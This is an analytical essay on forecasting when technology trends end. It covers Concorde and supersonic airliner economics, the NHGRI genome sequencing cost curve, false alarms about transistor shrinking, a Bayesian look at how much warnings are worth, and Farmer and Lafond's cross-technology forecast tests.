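Fuel was the main obstacle to closing the cost gap between supersonic and subsonic aircraft, because flying faster doesn't reduce the fuel needed per mile. Suppose fuel accounts for 20% of a subsonic aircraft's costs, and a supersonic rival uses twice as much fuel while its other costs are 25% higher. The supersonic aircraft's total costs are then 40% higher. If the price of fuel triples, the difference grows to 57%.

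#### Competition from larger aircraft

Supersonic airliners also had to compete with subsonic aircraft that were quickly becoming cheaper to run. From the 707 to the 747, speed rose by only 10% while the number of seats more than tripled. Costs rose proportionately less than the number of seats, so the cost per seat-mile fell. Concorde was more than twice as fast as a 747 but provided only half as many seat-miles per hour.

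Some travellers would pay for speed. A 1978 analysis cited by OTA estimated that business travellers would pay 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour, and other travellers 1.3 times. At those rates, someone earning $20 an hour would pay an extra $208 on business or $104 on holiday for a flight four hours shorter. Concorde flew about 70% full across the North Atlantic, though its fares were up to three times the average economy fare.

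Estimates of the wider market differed greatly. The 1978 analysis forecast that 80% of travellers between New York and Paris in 1995 would choose a supersonic flight if it cost 25% more, and 35% if it cost 75% more. The National Research Council was much less hopeful and thought passengers on discount fares, about 40% of the market, would pay at most 5% to 10% extra.

Concorde's small market raised the development cost per aircraft. Development cost $3.25 billion, which would have been $13 million per aircraft if the makers had sold 250. They delivered only 14, so it came to $232 million each, nearly three times the $80 million that airlines paid for each of the nine they bought. The makers gave the other five to British Airways and Air France, which were both state-owned.

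#### Sonic booms

A sonic boom follows an aircraft along the ground for as long as it flies faster than sound, not only at the moment it passes that speed. In 1964 the US government tested public reactions by having military jets produce up to eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States to a public backlash against supersonic test flights. Many other countries adopted similar bans. These left Concorde with ocean routes, although it could still fly over land at subsonic speed.

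#### The American programme and the oil shock

In 1963 President Kennedy announced a programme to build an American supersonic airliner, and Congress cancelled it in 1971. The National Research Council attributes the cancellation to doubts about profitability, environmental concerns and immature technology.

The fuel crisis that began in late 1973 came too late to be the main reason airliners stopped getting faster. Their speed had barely risen for 15 years, and Pan Am and TWA, two of the most important potential customers for Concorde, had given up their options on it in January 1973. Higher fuel prices did make a revival much harder, and Flight International dates the airlines' change of priorities to the crisis, when running costs and capacity became more important to them than speed.

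### What people knew beforehand

British manufacturers had doubts before the Concorde programme began. According to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a study in the late 1950s estimated that a supersonic flight between London and New York would cost five times as much to operate as one on existing jets. Designers then made the proposed aircraft larger and faster, but the industry members of the government's advisory committee remained sceptical. Early estimates of the development cost ranged from $165 million to $265 million. The actual cost was at least 12 times as high, before adjusting for inflation.

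The British and French governments went ahead anyway, for reasons that had little to do with these calculations. American companies had already won the market for subsonic jets. Cyril Musgrave, the senior civil servant at Britain's aviation ministry, later said Britain felt it "had to go above the speed of sound, or leave" the market. France wanted to build up its high-technology industries.

The Swedish aviation researcher Bo Lundberg gave the clearest warning in his 1962 paper *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*. He argued that subsonic aircraft would improve faster than supersonic ones, so a supersonic airliner would need considerably lower operating costs from the start to stay competitive. He considered this "far from possible", even on the most optimistic estimates, and expected pressure for lower subsonic fares to increase the losses. Wide-body aircraft soon brought the kind of improvement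 he had described.

Engineers had also begun to doubt the speed trend itself. In the 1960s, Robert Cockburn of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment noted in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that aircraft speeds had been doubling every decade for over 50 years, but argued that forecasters now needed a different basis for prediction. Airliner speeds had doubled more slowly than that. Cockburn correctly expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay of aviation. He also thought demand for supersonic flights would grow on long international routes, and did not foresee how badly Concorde would sell.

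Problems with noise and operating costs were predictable by 1967. As early as 1963, the FAA had asked designers of the American supersonic airliner to keep its sonic boom below 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising, and the Oklahoma City tests used booms of about that strength. FlightGlobal argues that few people in 1967 could have predicted the environmental pressure and economic trouble ahead, which is fair for the oil shock.

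Supersonic airliners had to compete with subsonic ones that were also improving, as Lundberg had said. This weakened one possible reply to the warnings, that new aircraft usually cost too much at first. OTA made the same point about the first trains, cars and aeroplanes, which became affordable after a series of smaller improvements.

By the end of the century, forecasters had stopped expecting faster airliners. In 1999 the UN climate panel's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* projected that the fleet's average speed would not rise much above 500 knots, or 575 mph, over the next 50 years. That has been right so far, although similar forecasts of little change were wrong year after year for solar installations.

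Boeing tried once more in 2001 with the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner designed to fly at 98% of the speed of sound. FlightGlobal wrote that a fast-jet revival was likely, at least in the United States. Boeing dropped the design in 2002 and turned to the 787, which flies at ordinary speeds but burns less fuel.

### Supersonic projects in 2026

No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since Concorde's last flight in 2003. The best-known successor is Overture, from the American company Boom Supersonic. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Overture is planned to fly at 1,800 km/h (about 1,120 mph) and have 60 to 80 seats.

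Boom first ran a prototype of the engine's core in November 2026 (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). The company plans to use the same core in a power-station turbine for data centres, which it will sell first. In October, Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, said that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

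American rules on supersonic flight are changing faster than the aircraft. In the summer of 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise limit that would cap a boom's pressure at the ground at 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fourteenth of the cruising limit it set in 1963. The FAA aims to finalise this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027. Congress is also considering a bill on supersonic flight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

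Aircraft can meet the limit using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, so a boom from an aircraft flying only slightly faster than sound bends upwards before it reaches the ground. The company Boom demonstrated this in February 2025. But the technique works only while the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 770 mph in still air. Flights over land could therefore be at most about a third faster than today's.

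NASA is trying a different approach with the X-59, a research aircraft shaped to soften its boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026), and reached its target speed and altitude a week later. The proposed rule would not permit flights whose softened boom exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the FAA wants more research first.

Overture would be slower than Concorde was in 1976. With 60 to 80 seats, it would supply 67,000 to 90,000 seat-miles per hour, more than a 707 but well under half of a 747's total. It could still succeed by charging high fares to few passengers, but the airlines' main fleets would remain subsonic.

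## The cost of sequencing a human genome

Sequencing a human genome means reading the order of its roughly three billion chemical units, called bases. The cost fell quickly until 2007 and extremely fast for the next four years. It is still falling, but much more slowly. The standard record of this cost comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US agency that paid for much of the first human genome. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) gives the whole series, from 2001 to 2022.

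| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 80% | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | About $540 | 23% | 32 months |

A cost that kept pace with Moore's law would halve every two years. The cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than that before 2008 and has fallen more slowly since 2012. The average fall of 23% a year in the last period includes a single drop in mid-2015, when the cost fell by two thirds in three months. Excluding that drop, the cost fell about 14% a year.

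The last figure in the table is calculated from the cost per million bases. The published costs per genome seem to be shifted by three rows from 2016 onwards, so their exact dates are unreliable, but they also end between $500 and $600.

### What the series measures

NHGRI did not add up the bills for actual human genomes. It collected reports from the sequencing centres it funded, worked out what they spent per megabase (a million bases), and calculated

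cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage.

Coverage is the average number of times a machine reads each base. Machines make mistakes and read DNA in short overlapping pieces, so they must read each stretch repeatedly. NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage for the older machines, which read 500 to 600 bases at a time, and 30-fold for most of the newer ones, which read 75 to 150. Largely because of this difference, the cost per genome fell only fivefold around the changeover, between October 2007 and April 2008, while the cost per megabase fell 26-fold.

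The series includes labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of the machines, spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, and nearly all the work of assembling and interpreting the sequence. Since 2008 it has also measured the cost of an easier job, because the centres could line up new data against the finished human genome instead of piecing each genome together from scratch.

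Real projects could cost much more than the series shows. The dog genome, which is about the size of ours, was published in 2005 and cost around $30 million, while the series gives $13.8 million for October of that year. Other estimates were lower than the series. In mid-2010 the series stood at $31,000, while NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010) put the cost at about $20,000 and the geneticist Francis Collins, a former director of the institute, gave $9,500 (Collins, in *A genome story*). These differences matter little when the cost fell a thousandfold, but they make it hard to say in which year a genome first cost $1,000.

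### Why the cost collapsed after 2007

The first human genome came from Sanger sequencing. This method makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases, sorts the copies by length in a thin tube, and reads the coloured label at the end of each. Each tube handles one fragment at a time. In slides for reporters, Jeffery Schloss, who ran NHGRI's technology grants, calculated that a 2003 machine with 96 tubes, reading about 1.8 million bases a day, would have needed 26 years to sequence one human genome (Schloss (2010)).

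Massively parallel sequencing does not need the tubes. In the version that became dominant, a machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass slide, adds one coloured base to each, photographs the slide, and repeats the process. Each photograph records the next base of every fragment, which spreads the cost of the camera and chemicals across all of them. By Schloss's figures, a parallel machine of 2007 read a billion bases in two and a half days, making its daily output over 200 times that of the older machine.

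The change of method directly accounts for only a small part of the fall in cost. The cost dropped fivefold while the centres were switching methods, then another 176-fold by January 2012 as manufacturers fitted more fragments onto each slide. By 2010 a machine could read more than 100 million fragments in a run.

NHGRI had helped to pay for this. In October 2004, it announced more than $38 million in grants, some for methods that could sequence a genome for $100,000 and some for methods that might eventually do it for $1,000 (NHGRI 2004). One recipient, 454 Life Sciences, was selling a parallel machine by 2005. Solexa was not among the recipients that October, but its method, which Illumina later sold, soon displaced the others. The institute credits the programme with only part of the progress.

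### What people forecast before 2008

NHGRI's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), a call for grant applications, reported that most researchers expected Sanger sequencing, the old method, to get no cheaper than about $5 million per genome. The cost was $7.1 million when the centres abandoned it. NHGRI also named a likely replacement, which read many fragments at once while extending them base by base, and expected it to cut costs 100-fold. Shendure and three colleagues (2004) warned in a review that the exponential trend was "by no means guaranteed" and that the largest savings might require radical changes to the machines.

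Of the cases so far, this one best supports forecasting from the mechanism rather than from the past trend. The institute set a five-year target of $100,000 per genome for the new methods, and the cost fell below that level between July and October 2009, five years after the first grants. Extending the old trend from October 2007 would have given a cost of $1.3 million in October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, about 170 times lower.

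Others expected even faster progress. Fight Aging!'s *Calibration Point For Falling DNA Sequencing Costs* (2005) reported that the start-up Helicos claimed it would sell a machine by 2007 that could sequence a genome for $5,000. In March 2006, Science (2006) wrote that at least one company expected to reach $100,000 by the end of the year. Health Imaging's *Conference* (2007) reported that Collins, then still NHGRI's director, told a 2007 conference that the cost would probably fall to $100,000 within a year. Drug Discovery News' *Slashing genome prices* (2008) reported that Complete Genomics promised to offer $5,000 genomes by the second quarter of 2009.

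| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Forecast | NHGRI series reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | NHGRI | $100,000 by 2009 | 2009 |
| 2004 | NHGRI | $1,000 by about 2014 | 2019 |
| 2005 | Helicos | $5,000 by 2007 | Early 2014 |
| 2006 | A company cited in Science | $100,000 by the end of 2006 | 2009 |
| 2007 | Collins | $100,000 by about 2008 | 2009 |
| 2008 | Complete Genomics | $5,000 by mid-2009 | Early 2014 |
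| 2010 | Collins | $1,000 by 2014 or 2015 | 2019 |
| 2010 | A speaker from Illumina | $1,000 by about 2012 | 2019 |

The specialists who made these forecasts were either about right or too optimistic. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, since a firm can sell a genome for less than the centres' average cost, and firms seeking customers or investors have reason to promise a lot. Still, sequencing is a doubtful example of a trend that beat its forecasts, although it beat Moore's law and surprised people outside the field. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence*, looking back in 2010 at the hopes of a decade earlier, counted very fast sequencing among the unexpected achievements.

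### The $1,000 genome

The $1,000 genome was the field's best-known target because at that price doctors might sequence patients routinely. NHGRI had once listed it among technological leaps so distant "as to be almost fictional", in a passage quoted in slides from AACN, an American nursing school association. By 2004 the institute thought reaching the target might take as long as ten years. *RFA-HG-07-021*, a later NHGRI call for grant applications, allowed another five to ten years, at a time when a genome still cost $5–10 million.

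After costs collapsed, expectations became bolder. In October 2010 Suzanne Wakelin of Illumina predicted the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010) said the rapid growth of sequencing supported this optimism and showed "no signs of abating". Collins expected the $1,000 genome to take four or five years. NHGRI cautioned in August 2010 that going from $10,000 to $1,000 would "not be a trivial endeavor", though it did not say progress would slow.

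Extrapolating the trend would have supported Wakelin. If the cost had kept falling by 80% a year, it would have dropped from $7,666 in January 2012 to $1,000 by the spring of 2013, and to a small fraction of a cent by 2022. Instead, it was still above $5,000 in the summer of 2013.

Illumina announced in January 2014 that its HiSeq X Ten system could deliver the first $1,000 genome (Biometric Update, *$1,000 genome will improve health, lower healthcare costs*). By that measure, NHGRI's original ten-year estimate was almost exactly right. But the centres' own costs fell to about $1,360 only in July 2015, after they had begun using the new system, and did not fall below $1,000 until 2019.

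### The slowdown

Between April and October 2012, the cost of sequencing a genome rose by $717, or 12%, to $6,618. Grant, in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, called this the first increase since records began. The cost had also risen in mid-2005, but only by 0.1%, which is too small to see on a graph.

In a May 2013 commentary, Neil Hall, a parasitologist at the University of Liverpool, cited the rise in sequencing costs to argue that genomics had relied too heavily on falling prices. "No new doors will be opened by cheaper, faster sequencing", he wrote, so new ideas would become more valuable, and researchers should stop promising medicine based on cheap genomes. Hall said he was being provocative and acknowledged that the latest figures showed costs falling again, but he saw no reason to expect a revolution in methods soon. He was right that the steep fall had ended, but two years later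 the cost fell by two thirds without a new method.

One possible reason for the slowdown is a change in what the centres sequenced. Medical projects grew from 32% of their output in the last quarter of 2011 to 54% a year later. Many such projects read only the genes, which takes extra preparation, so the shift may have raised the average cost per megabase. Accounting changes are a poor explanation. NHGRI stopped counting some development costs after 2004 and merged its cost categories in 2009, but it made no comparable change around 2012.

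NHGRI also cut the centres' combined budget by 22% in 2012, from $110 million to $86 million. The timing of the rise in unit costs doesn't fit a drop in output, although lower output could have raised them because the centres still had to pay for their staff and machines. Output was lowest in the quarter ending in July, when costs were nearly flat, and 62% higher in the following quarter, when costs rose.

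Some users began to want more data per genome. Cancer researchers may read a tumour and healthy tissue at more than 90-fold coverage, and others pay extra for machines that read longer stretches of DNA. These users spend more, but that cannot explain the slowdown in the series, because NHGRI assumed 30-fold coverage throughout.

The remaining explanations are the maturity of the method and the power of one supplier. Manufacturers could make the jump from hundreds of simultaneous reactions to 100 million only once, and afterwards they had to improve a process that was already highly parallel.

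Illumina's dominance probably contributed to the plateau of 2012 to 2015 too. NHGRI dropped the two rival systems from its reports in early 2013, just as prices were levelling off. Illumina then lowered costs in 2015 with largely unchanged chemistry, mainly by running many machines side by side, so the method allowed lower costs than those of the plateau. A company facing strong competition might have cut prices sooner, although it would still have needed time to develop the new system.

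### Did anything signal it?

In June 2008, Rob Carlson, after whom the "Carlson curves" of DNA sequencing and synthesis are named, warned in *"Learning Curves" and Genomics* (Carlson, 2008) that buyers would not benefit from cheaper technology until several providers competed. He thought this would probably require several different technologies, but he did not expect progress in the technology itself to slow.

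The data gave forecasters little help in judging whether the collapse in cost had ended. The cost fell by only 8% between April and October 2010, which could have looked like the end, but it fell by 73% over the next twelve months. When it barely moved in the three months to January 2012, a forecaster who remembered 2010 had good reason to wait before concluding that the collapse was over.

The switch to parallel machines was much easier to foresee. In March 2005, GEN (2005) quoted a view that the big Sanger machines were "nearing the end of their technological life cycle". By August 2007, according to NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster*, several technologies that could potentially lower the cost to $100,000 a genome were already on sale or due within months. In 2011, nobody could point to a similar technology that was about to replace the parallel machines.

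### Prices up to 2026

The NHGRI series ended in 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single series will replace it, because laboratories now use many kinds of machine for different purposes. Most later figures are manufacturers' prices, which tend to be lower than full costs because they don't necessarily include the labour, equipment and overheads that NHGRI counted.

In 2022 Illumina, which then had about 80% of the market, announced a machine that would sequence a genome for $200 (Genetic Literacy Project, *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code*, 2022). In 2025 the company still gave a price of around $200 and described a strategy that no longer centred on the cost per billion bases (Illumina, 2025). *Sequencing Costs* (mathurind, 2025), an independent guide, suggested budgeting $3 per billion bases on most leading machines, or about $270 for a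 genome at 30-fold coverage.

Illumina's rivals are cheaper. Ultima Genomics claimed a $100 genome in 2022, according to Oxford Global's *How the $100 Genome Could Reshape the Sequencing Landscape*, which also notes that Illumina's patents are expiring. The Chinese-founded company MGI offers genomes for less than $100 on a system that handles up to 50,000 a year (Medical Design Briefs' *Sequencing Beyond the Human Genome Project*). In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a benchtop machine that also sequences a genome for $100, half of Illumina's price (Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant*, 2026). Ultima Genomics' *Whole genome sequencing* now lists a price of $60 per genome on the company's latest model.

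The lowest advertised price has fallen from $100 to $60 in about four years, or 12% a year. Comparing Illumina's $200 in 2022 with Element's $100 in 2026 gives a fall of about 18% a year. Either way, sequencing is still getting cheaper at roughly the pace of the late 2010s, and the steep fall of 2008 to 2011 has not resumed.

The maturity of the method probably contributed more to the slowdown than the lack of competition did. Illumina now has serious competitors, which charge between a third and a half of its price. If that gap is a fair measure of Illumina's market power, the lack of competition had kept prices at two to three times the competitive level. That markup is large, but much smaller than the 900-fold fall in price during the steep years.

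The cheapest genomes may differ in quality. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima's previous model made six times as many single-base errors as Illumina's own machine, and said that Ultima measured its accuracy after excluding 4.2% of the genome. Illumina has an interest in that result. Long-read sequencing costs more, but it can detect large rearrangements that short reads miss. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* reports that Oxford Nanopore, which makes long-read machines, is aiming for about $345 per genome.

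## Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

A warning sign helps a forecaster only if it appears more often when a trend is about to end than when it will continue. Histories of trends that ended can't show whether this is true, because they leave out warnings about trends that continued. The table sorts the five cases by whether anyone warned that the trend would end and whether it did.

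| | Trend ended or slowed sharply | Trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had warned | Clock frequency, around 2005; airliner speed, 1960s; solar installations, 2026 | Solar installations, 2000s to 2025; shale oil and gas, from 2013 |
| No clear warning | Sequencing cost, after 2011 | Sequencing cost, 2008 to 2011 |

Solar power appears twice because forecasters wrongly predicted for two decades that it would level off, then correctly predicted a fall after China's pricing reform. Some of these placements are debatable. The fall in solar may be a pause. Growth in US oil output has slowed since 2019, and supporters of David Hughes could count that as a partial success.

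Warnings came before three of the four endings, but also during two of the three stretches of continued progress. Seven entries are far too few to measure either rate. People have been predicting the end of transistor shrinking for about fifty years, which provides a longer record.

### False alarms about shrinking transistors

In 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead's *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* worked out which physical effects would set the minimum size of a transistor. The strictest limits were electrical breakdown of the thin insulator under the transistor's gate and current punching through between its two ends. The paper also listed power as a limit on the frequency of some circuits, including the CMOS type that later became standard. Power did stop clock frequencies from rising 33 years later, but the paper gave no date for that limit, so it was little help for forecasting.

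Gordon Moore gave a more useful warning in 1975. According to the trade magazine Solid State Technology, he split the growth in components per chip into three sources (smaller features, larger chips and cleverer design) and saw that design could add little more. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two. The transistor count of Intel's leading processors then doubled every 1.96 years, by Gelsinger's calculation.

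#### The limits of light

Most of the false alarms concerned lithography, in which chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. The smallest feature they can print is about

R = k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the lens's size) and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. In 1977 experts put k₁ at 1, the shortest practical wavelength at 0.24 micrometres (µm) and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. This gives a limit of 1.44 µm, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before it mattered.

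The figure of 0.167 came from a requirement on depth of focus, the margin within which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is roughly 0.5λ/NA², so a larger lens reduces it. Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, λ/NA. Setting 0.5λ/NA² equal to 3λ/NA gives an aperture of 0.167.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) showed that the formula was sound but none of the three numbers was fixed. Lens makers, led by Nikon and Canon, built much larger lenses of a different type. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the aperture and k₁ both at 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 µm, a sixth of the original limit.

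By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 µm and expected another method to replace light within three or four years. They were wrong again, because engineers switched to lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and later filled the gap between lens and silicon with water, which raises the numerical aperture above 1. At an aperture of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.25, the limit is 36 nm. Solid State Technology describes machines that print 35 nm features.

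In January 2002, Levinson wrote in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* that the 45 nm generation would need a successor to conventional light unless somebody invented a very different way of using it. Water immersion arguably met that condition. Chipmakers also began printing the finest patterns in two passes at about this size, according to Semiconductor Digest. Levinson's statement was therefore defensible as worded, but a reader who missed the condition would have expected light to fail years too early. Lithographers joked that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away, according to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*.

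Believing these warnings was expensive. IBM had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by 1994. SemiWiki attributes its failure mostly to the mistaken assumption that light could not print features below 0.25 µm.

#### The Red Brick Wall

In the 1999 edition of the ITRS, the chip industry's roadmap, requirements with no known solution ("red bricks") filled so much of the tables beyond 2005 that people called them the "Red Brick Wall". The 2001 edition said that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003.

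The most serious obstacle was again the gate insulator, a layer of silicon dioxide. It has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks so that the gate can still control the current beneath it, but below about 2 nm, electrons start to tunnel through. The 1999 edition called for an insulator equivalent to 1.0 to 1.5 nm of silicon dioxide by 2005 (Burggraaf, 2000, *1999 ITRS*).

The industry reached this limit when predicted. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) recounts that the insulator had thinned to 1.2 nm, or five atoms, in the chips Intel began making in 2003. Leakage through it was about 100 times what it had been two years earlier. Intel made the insulator no thinner in the next generation, though it kept shrinking the rest of the transistor.

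Intel solved the problem by changing the insulator's material. How well the gate controls the current depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to k/d, where d is the insulator's thickness and k is the material's dielectric constant. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. An insulator with a k of 20 could be 6 nm thick and give the gate as much control as 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide, while letting far fewer electrons through.

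Finding a material that worked took about a decade. For the first two years every candidate trapped stray charge, until engineers learned to deposit the insulator one layer of atoms at a time. The new transistors then switched too slowly because the insulator interacted badly with the silicon gate above it, so Intel replaced the gate with metal. Intel had working transistors with a hafnium-based insulator in 2003 and began mass production in 2007. IBM and Texas Instruments also committed to hafnium, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*.

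ITRS had therefore named the right component and nearly the right year, but anyone who took the wall as a forecast that transistors would stop shrinking was wrong. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the roadmap committee, had told Burggraaf that the wall was "simply the end of the present scaling approach". By then, researchers had built prototype transistors with other insulators.

Ambitious targets for clock frequency had made the limit look closer. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002) explains that planners had required future transistors to sustain past growth in clock frequency, which led them to specify extremely thin insulators.

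The industry also published such warnings to prevent the problems they described. Kahng alternatively defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research. If companies respond by spending the money and solving the problem, the warning has served its purpose but is recorded as a false alarm.

#### Atoms and money

Other warnings in the late 1990s concerned the size of atoms. CNET reported that Moore told an Intel conference that chipmakers would reach "some finite limits" within several years. In 1999 the Intel scientist Paul Packan warned that transistors would soon contain fewer than 100 atoms and become impossible to control. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) noted that earlier predictions of a standstill had failed, but accepted that there was a physical limit somewhere.

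Chipmakers kept making progress by changing the transistor's materials and shape. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, credits strained silicon, which carries more current; the new insulator and gate; and a fin-shaped transistor, which gives the gate better control over the current. None of these changes removed the atomic limit, which chipmakers have not yet reached.

Cost was the other supposed barrier. In the mid-1990s Intel was spending $1.1 billion on one factory and $1.3 billion on another, and many people took this as a sign that Moore's law would soon end. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* puts the cost of today's factories at ten times as much. Its author, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, has a record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law by his own count.

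Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, explains why expensive factories did not stop the trend:

cost per transistor = cost per unit of area × area per transistor.

If a new generation raises the cost of each square millimetre by 30% but halves the area of a transistor, each transistor becomes 35% cheaper. Holt's figures showed the cost per transistor still falling in 2016, even though the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before.

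MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that, according to the latest roadmap, shrinking transistors further would become uneconomic after 2021. Manufacturers have since released denser chips, so this warning was also premature, but progress has slowed. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* dates the slowdown to around 2010 and notes that in September 2022 Nvidia's Jensen Huang considered the law dead, while Gelsinger, then head of Intel, disagreed.

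### How much should a warning change a forecast?

Bayes' theorem gives the answer if we know how often warnings occur in each situation. Writing E for "the trend ends within five years" and W for "someone warns that it will",

P(E | W) = P(W | E) P(E) / [P(W | E) P(E) + P(W | not E) P(not E)].

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a trend has a 20% chance of ending in any five-year period. Warnings precede 90% of endings, but they also occur in 60% of the periods when the trend continues. The last column replaces that 60% with 10%.

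| Out of 100 five-year periods | 60% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, and the trend ends | 18 | 18 |
| Warning, and the trend continues | 48 | 8 |
| No warning, and the trend ends | 2 | 2 |
| No warning, and the trend continues | 32 | 72 |
| Chance of an end after a warning | 27% | 69% |
| Chance of an end without a warning | 6% | 3% |

If warnings precede nearly every ending but false alarms are also frequent, a warning raises the chance that a trend will end only from 20% to 27%. If the false alarm rate is reduced to 10%, a warning raises that chance to 69%. A history that covered only the trends that ended would make the two kinds of warning look equally good.

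A second warning often adds little because experts tend to repeat one another's reasons, as lithographers did about the wavelength of light. An independent second warning would raise the estimate from 27% to 36%, but one that repeats the first argument would barely change it.

In a large industry, somebody is nearly always predicting the end of a trend. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* finds that people have been discussing the end of Moore's law since the late 1990s, and quotes Intel's Mark Bohr joking that it is always ten years away. If warnings occur in every period, hearing one leaves the chance at 20%, so a forecaster has to look at what kind of warning it is.

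### Which signs distinguish an ending?

The table compares four kinds of sign across the five cases and the record of transistor shrinkage.

| Sign | Present before an ending | Also present while a trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| A cost that rises with each step | Clock frequency (power); airliner speed (fuel) | Transistor shrinkage (leakage, factories) |
| Buyers who stop paying for more | Airliner speed; solar in 2026 | Shale, when oil prices fell in 2014–16 |
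| Dependence on one policy or supplier | Solar in 2026 (China); sequencing (Illumina) | Solar before 2025 |
| No demonstrated substitute | Clock frequency; sequencing | No clear example |

The evidence that rising heat or fuel use can end a trend comes from two cases, clock speed and flight speed, and engineers had estimated the increase in advance both times. Chip factories also became more expensive with each step, but chip density kept rising because denser chips more than paid for the added expense. The important measure is the cost of each unit of what buyers want, after any savings. Faster clocks did nothing to remove the extra heat they produced, and faster flight saved crew time but not fuel.

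As a warning sign, buyers' reluctance is easier to recognise afterwards. Pan Am and TWA did not give up their options on Concorde until 1973, long after ordinary airliners had stopped getting faster. Solar developers postponed projects in 2026 because their expected returns had fallen, largely as a result of the change in Chinese policy, so the delays are hardly a separate sign.

Dependence on policy is by itself a poor sign that a trend will stop, because solar power relied on government support throughout the two decades when forecasters underestimated it. An announced withdrawal of that support is much more informative. Forecasters used China's announcement to predict a fall before it happened, but this is only one case. The evidence that a dominant supplier signals a slowdown is weaker still. Rob Carlson warned in 2008 that buyers of sequencing needed competition, but people blamed Illumina's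 dominance for the slowdown only after prices had levelled off.

The lack of a demonstrated substitute looks like the most useful of the four. Around 2001, chip engineers faced two kinds of leakage. Current tunnelled through the gate insulator, and they already had prototypes made with other materials to address this. Current also flowed through transistors that were switched off, and they had no such remedy for that. In 2016, Holt still described a transistor that might avoid this second problem as a research project. The industry overcame the tunnelling and kept shrinking transistors, while the second kind of leakage helped stop clock frequencies from rising.

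A working substitute doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. X-ray lithography and Concorde both worked but cost too much. A trend can also continue when no substitute is in sight, since the experts of 1977 did not foresee the lenses that would make their limit obsolete. For clock frequency, Jan Rabaey's textbook noted the lack of a substitute ten years before the halt. For sequencing, the lack of a substitute looks like a warning only in hindsight. Forecasters in 2010 still predicted a $1,000 genome within a few years and did not treat the lack of a successor to parallel machines as a reason for doubt.

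## How well trends hold across many technologies

To learn how often a trend that has run for some years keeps going, researchers have to apply one forecasting rule to many technologies and measure the errors, rather than study individual histories. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 products that had been getting cheaper, including transistors, polystyrene, beer and solar panels.

### Testing one rule on 53 technologies

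Their model is the random walk with drift, so the forecast starts from the latest actual cost, not from a line fitted through the past data, and continues at the average past rate:

forecast of y_(t+τ) = y_t + μτ,

where y_t is the logarithm of the cost now, τ is the number of years ahead, and μ is estimated as the average yearly change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, so a freak price in either year distorts the forecast.

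Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by making forecasts from each past date, using only the six years of data up to that date, and comparing them with what happened up to 20 years later. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, but many overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap by running the same procedure on simulated technologies.

Forecasts under this model go wrong for two reasons. New random shocks to the cost pile up after the forecast date, and the past average may differ from the true rate. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, the expected squared error is

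K²(τ + τ²/m).

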